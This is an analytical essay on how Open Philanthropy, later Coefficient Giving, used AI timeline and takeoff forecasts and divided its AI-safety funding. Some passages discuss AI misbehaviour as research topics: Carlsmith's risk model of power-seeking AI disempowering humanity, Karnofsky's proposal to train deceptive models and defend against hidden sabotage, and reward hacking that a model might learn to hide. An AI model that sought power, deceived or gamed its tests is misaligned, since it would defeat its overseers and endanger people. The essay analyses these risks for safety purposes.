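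More recent forecasters have kept the idea of effective computation but replaced its biological basis. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much effective computation an automated programmer would need. The group defined an automated programmer as AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The group said its timelines had become slightly shorter, and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them.

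Alexander says most current forecasts put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as the current median forecast. Because AGI has not arrived, this only compares Cotra's forecast with current ones.

### Power-seeking, takeoff and a brittle spreadsheet

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) asks how likely it is that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He broke the question into six steps, each conditional on the ones before, and gave a probability for each:

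1. Building AI that plans and understands its strategic situation becomes feasible: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy it: 80%.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
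6. The result is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The third step is close to Karnofsky's question about how hard alignment is, but its 40% probability is too near the middle to settle whether caution or competition should take priority. It is also a subjective estimate, so it gives people who already disagree little reason to change their minds.

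Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up its own development. Davidson's median estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. According to Alexander, the feedback loop moved the model's median date for artificial general intelligence from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's figures for growth since 2020, Davidson's model gives 2030.

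Davidson and Carlsmith also built a spreadsheet model, which Open Philanthropy did not publish. Karnofsky said it was too brittle for high-stakes decisions. Biological anchors had a similar weakness, since correcting only its rate of algorithmic progress would have brought its forecast close to current ones.

### What did the investigations change?

Open Philanthropy's investigations clearly influenced Karnofsky's sense of urgency. He called the biological anchors report the biggest input into his thinking on timelines, apart from inputs that depended on trusting other people's judgement, and he drew on it for the forecasts in his "most important century" series.

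The effect on spending is harder to find. When Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, she wrote that in theory Open Philanthropy should now give AI risk more money relative to pandemic risk. In practice this changed little, because Open Philanthropy had already wanted to spend more on AI but lacked the capacity to find and assess enough grants. She expected the biggest change in behaviour to be her expressing urgency more forcefully, for example when recruiting.

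Yudkowsky sees more influence, and thinks it was harmful. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), he said he believed that Open Philanthropy's timelines and estimates of AI risk were mistaken and "in control of funding", and he invited readers to prove him wrong. Cotra's account is evidence that late timelines didn't hold down total funding, but it doesn't address whether those beliefs affected which people and projects got the money.

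Open Philanthropy's leaders did not credit the investigations when they explained how their strategy had developed. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen pointed to rapid AI progress, wider expert concern, new experimental evidence of misbehaviour by AI systems and growing geopolitical competition. They listed research on timelines and takeoff speeds among the kinds of work they valued, but did not attribute any particular grant or policy position to it. A public essay may leave out a lot of internal reasoning, so the investigations may have influenced decisions in ways that were not recorded.

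There is also reason to expect that the investigations had less influence on the choice of goals, because a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can help a funder decide how quickly to act, but not whether tighter regulation would reduce the risk or push development to less careful countries. Takeoff speed bears more directly on goals, but a median estimate of three years with wide uncertainty is compatible with both narrow and broad strategies.

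Open Philanthropy also paid outsiders to challenge its conclusions. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays on the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2043 and on the risk of catastrophe if it arrives by 2070. The contest drew 135 entries, and two essays won first prizes of $50,000 each. One argued that financial markets were not pricing in the arrival of such AI within 30 years, and the other disputed an analogy between evolution and AI training. One staff member said afterwards that people should not assume the winners had collectively moved the judges' views very much.

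Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its write-up of a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* explained that this award was separate from the contest prizes. Berger and Oehlsen later wrote, incorrectly, that it was the contest's "top prize", given for a paper that strongly challenged the funder's thinking.

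That challenge pointed towards slower progress. Rose Hadshar and the institute compared the tournament's forecasts with Cotra's inputs. The median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while Cotra had expected $1 billion in 2025. On spending, at least, Cotra's estimate was closer to what happened than the prize-winning challenge was.

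## How did the funder divide its money, and is strategic clarity still the bottleneck?

Open Philanthropy could not wait for its investigations to settle these questions before it gave money away. In his December 2020 essay on AI governance, Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that it had made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on governance, 17 of them in 2020. Open Philanthropy concentrated on four kinds of work:

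- Research into how AI might develop and which intermediate goals would help, for example at GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford. The findings could tell the funder what else was worth funding.
- Research and advocacy for the few goals it already thought were good, such as better ways to gain high assurance in AI systems and wider awareness of how hard that is.
- Field-building, including scholarships and career advice. Capable people who care about the problem are useful whichever goals turn out to be right.
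- Training and advice for governments and companies, for example from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Officials have to make decisions about AI whether or not anyone has worked out a strategy.

Only the advocacy required Open Philanthropy to have picked a goal. Berger and Oehlsen later said the funder emphasized research, institutions and training early on because of uncertainty. They added that it gave grantees a lot of freedom and supported many who disagreed with one another about the risks and the remedies. Muehlhauser did not say how much money went to each kind of work. He guessed what share of each grant supported governance as a whole, but those guesses played no official role in the budget.

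He had run into sign uncertainty less often with technical alignment grants but did not explain why. One likely reason is that a regulation or subsidy can change which countries and companies lead in AI, and people disagree about who should. A method for making AI do what its designers intend is of some use no matter who leads. Karnofsky had listed alignment research first among the things worth doing under both the caution and competition frames, but by 2025 he was stressing how it could backfire.

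### Visibility, safeguards and capacity

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was using a different scheme, which covered technical work as well as governance. Berger and Oehlsen divided the programme into three parts. "Visibility" means knowing what AI systems can do and where the technology is heading. "Safeguards" are measures that make the worst outcomes less likely, such as information security, methods for detecting bad behaviour, safety standards and legislation. "Capacity" covers fellowships, career programmes and conferences that bring people into the field.

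The visibility category includes strategic analysis and forecasts of timelines and takeoff, along with tests of AI models and journalism. In 2020, a central purpose of the first kind of governance grant had been to find out which goals were good. Most of the visibility work describes AI and its risks, and someone still has to decide what to do about them. The list of safeguards is much longer than the few goals Muehlhauser was willing to name in 2020, and it includes proposals to make large developers adopt certain safety practices, such as California's SB 53. Berger and Oehlsen had become willing to back more goals, though they still reported substantial uncertainty about how policies would affect the risks and planned to test several approaches and adjust.

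### From $168 million to $1 billion

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

It gave two main reasons for the hurry. Transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and many new donors might soon enter the field, so organisations needed money now to be ready to grow. A funder can accept both reasons and still be unsure which goals are good.

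Alexander Berger, the chief executive, gave a further reason in March, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He wrote that a lack of talent and strategic clarity had held back the early work on AI. By early 2025, more capable models had made safety experiments more informative, and the technical team no longer saw a shortage of promising research approaches as its main obstacle. The team was now short of money and talent. It made more than 200 grants in 2025, totaling $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. These grants are good evidence that the funder could find technical projects it liked, but they don't show that anyone had compared whole research agendas in the way Karnofsky wanted.

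The funder's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Epoch AI, whose measurements exposed the errors in the biological anchors forecast, received $68 million over three years, more than double what it had received over the previous four years. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, expanding its data and benchmarking work and starting programmes on the economics of AI.

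The Resolution grant is more than twice as large as Epoch's, but the difference is weak evidence about the balance between technical and strategic work, because Epoch is only partly a strategy organisation. Epoch's data can show how fast AI is improving, which matters a great deal for deciding how fast to spend, but not whether tighter regulation would do good. None of the funder's published totals separates strategy research from technical work, so the share going to strategy research is unknown.

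### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Forecasting, which looks close to strategy research, lost its own budget. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving added a notice to its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, announcing that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It had planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on the proposals and now expected to support fewer of them. It closed the fund on 30 March but still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for AI. It gave no reason in its notices of the wind-down and the closure. One forum commenter put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, less than 5% of the $351 million committed to AI safety work that year.

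*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), a post by someone who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold, argues against such spending. The author estimated that funders linked to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and could not find a decision that had demonstrably gone better as a result. By contrast, animal welfare campaigners could point to hens out of cages, and malaria charities to lives saved. The author argued that hits-based giving also requires a funder to stop making bets that don't succeed. There is no evidence that this argument influenced the closure.

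The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which had received tens of millions of dollars, replied that forecasts had informed some very important decisions, but that many of the details were confidential. The chief executive compared forecasting research to think tank work, whose influence is also hard to measure. Another reader thought that evidence of influence would not be enough, because nobody had shown whether the influence was good or bad. This is the same problem of sign uncertainty, here in research meant to help people decide what to do.

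In a LessWrong comment on *Forecasting is way overrated*, someone who makes AI forecasts distinguished two kinds of work. In the first, many people spend a little time on a precisely worded question and someone combines their answers into a probability. The commenter was much more enthusiastic about the second kind, long investigations like Open Philanthropy's, which are valuable mainly for the new ways of thinking they introduce. The author replied that the post was mostly about the first kind. The fund's grants for platforms, tournaments and forecasting methods also went mostly to the first kind, so closing the fund is weak evidence that Coefficient Giving had lost interest in strategy.

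### Who would do the strategy?

Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, who had been doing this work for the funder, all left in 2025. Berger was glad that outside organisations could now employ people like them, but felt a growing need for researchers who could turn big-picture ideas into grants. For example, he said a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety research is still a long way from a plan for funding such work.

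In the same year the funder set up a team to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Claire Zabel, who leads the team, ran the funder's capacity-building grants from 2018 to 2024, according to her Coefficient Giving profile. The team researches which new projects such a world would need, looks for people to start them and sometimes funds them itself.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advertisement, *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, shows that many strategic questions remained open. One senior researcher would help decide how good a grant has to be to deserve funding, which threats to prioritise and which areas to expand. According to the advertisement, the funder lacked "the time or the specialized depth" to answer many such questions well. Other researchers would look for projects that could make good use of tens of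 billions of dollars, or study which physical technologies advanced AI might suddenly make possible. Salaries for senior researchers went up to $416,000.

Unlike the worldview investigations, these jobs were meant to produce tentative answers quickly, and the funder discouraged applicants who would rather spend a year on one question. This approach suits a funder that expects to make large decisions soon, but it leaves less room for slow reports that other people can check and argue with.

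Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its impact. It has cut steps from its approval process, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that would bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Starting an organisation still takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant to an existing one, because someone has to decide what is missing, find a founder and help with the plans.

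The staff shortage and the lack of strategic clarity overlap. Some of the missing staff would investigate applications already waiting, which mainly requires good judgement about people and projects. Others would decide which projects ought to exist, a question Karnofsky wanted more people to work on in 2022. Those decisions could soon involve much more money. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that new donors could give around $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI go public and the donors spend 10% of their assets annually. He also denied that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", though Smith described it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

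### Karnofsky's thirty-nine projects

Karnofsky had meanwhile become much more optimistic about finding things to do. In July 2025 he recorded a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, published as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He listed 39 projects he wanted to see, including training deceptive models to learn how to detect deception, protecting AI systems from hidden sabotage and stockpiling better masks against pandemics. He had no actions to recommend when he wrote his "most important century" series, but he said someone could now join an organisation, take on a defined problem and find out whether they had solved it.

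Karnofsky used to expect little from alignment research, even while Open Philanthropy was funding it. By 2025 he wanted to "shovel people into it, shovel money into it". He was less keen on expanding work on US federal policy, which he thought already had slightly too much investment given the unwelcoming political climate.

At the time of the interview, Karnofsky worked at Anthropic and was married to its president. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about bias legitimate and told listeners not to take his views on trust. That concern applies most directly to his case for working at Anthropic. Berger's letter supports his claim that technical work has become easier to find, although Berger runs the organisation Karnofsky co-founded.

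In 2022, Karnofsky thought it was worthwhile for funders to build up money while they waited for strategic clarity. Funders who did so now have far more to spend it on. This could be because someone answered the strategic questions, or because people found useful work to do while the questions remained unanswered.

He had reached a firm view on one of them. Karnofsky thinks many AI companies want to race and would welcome a cautious competitor's withdrawal, so he rejects the common view that every company would like to slow down but fears losing to the others. He would like AI progress to be slower, but thinks it would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He therefore favours having a competitive company develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. Critics reply that Anthropic's efforts to keep up make the race worse. His position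 depends on a judgement about other companies' motives, and he cited no research that had settled the matter.

Most of the evidence suggests that researchers found work to do without first answering the strategic questions. Karnofsky attributes the change in alignment research to AI systems becoming capable enough to experiment on. Researchers can now try to reduce "reward hacking", in which a model satisfies the test without doing the intended task, and measure whether it happens less. But a drop may only mean that the model has learned to hide it better. Karnofsky thought the models of July 2025 were still weak enough for researchers to partly rule this out. Even if a method did reduce reward hacking, people would still have to judge whether its wider effects were good.

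He remained very unsure on that point. An alignment technique could draw people away from a better one, create false confidence, or help a small group seize power with obedient AI. Wiblin suggested that some projects now had a 60% chance of doing good if they had any effect. Karnofsky accepted that this was more reasonable for effects over a few decades, but he thought the odds for the very long run were even worse than 51 to 49.

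If a project would do either one unit of good or one unit of harm, its expected value is ten times as high at 60 to 40 odds of doing good as at 51 to 49. The first gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units and the second 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. At 51 to 49, a funder that could tell the good projects from the bad ones in advance, and funded only the good ones, would get an average of 0.51 units for each project it considered, about 25 times as much as it would get by funding them all. So if Karnofsky's odds are right, strategic clarity would still be worth a great deal, but he doubts whether anyone can have it about the very long run.

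A large funder can partly make up for a lack of strategic clarity by spreading its money across many projects. Karnofsky agreed that doubling all the safety work in the field would probably have better odds than a single project, because some of the mistakes would cancel out. With 2,500 independent projects of equal size, each with a 51% chance of being good and a 49% chance of being bad, the chance that the good ones outnumber the bad ones is about 84%. Berger describes a similar policy at Coefficient Giving, which has no single theory of how to make AI go well and supports work that seems good across many possible futures. But real projects are not independent. If helping a careful company keep up with its rivals makes the race more dangerous, every grant based on the opposite assumption will do worse, however many there are.

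### Should the money go to advocacy instead?

Jason Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that the field already had enough clarity to act. In a series of posts summarised in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that there were three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and said the ratio should be reversed. He thought abstract research had been vital when the field was new, but that this work was largely complete. Without advocates, he argued, good policy ideas have almost no chance against political opposition. Green-Lowe was also raising money for his own organisation.

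Some readers defended the research on the grounds that a field should consider many ideas and promote only a few. Green-Lowe agreed that people could reasonably propose five or ten times as many ideas as they turned into policy. But he objected to their spending five or ten times as long on proposing ideas as on drafting them, because he thought proposing an idea should be the quicker step.

A harder objection was that advocacy might succeed and do harm. In the replies to *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one reader argued that stricter rules would push investment towards countries with lighter ones, which is close to Muehlhauser's first example of sign uncertainty. Another answered that a company could escape American or Californian regulation only by giving up business there, not just by moving a new data centre abroad. If a law applies to everyone who sells in a large market, this is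 a good answer to the fear that existing companies will leave, but a weaker one to the worry that new investment will help developers who don't need that market.

*And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a post that supports Green-Lowe's case, concedes that research is safer to fund. Failed research usually wastes effort, whereas advocacy can make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. The post argues that people who think transformative AI could arrive within five years should take some of those risks anyway, since research may not produce results in time.

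Short timelines make delay riskier, but they don't reduce the harm a bad law would do. The case for advocacy is therefore strongest for measures that already have broad support among experts, such as outside audits and risk assessments before release. It is much weaker for measures that would slow all AI companies or favour some over others, because experts still disagree about whether those would help. Coefficient Giving has not had to choose between research and advocacy. In 2026, it hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington while also advertising for strategy researchers.
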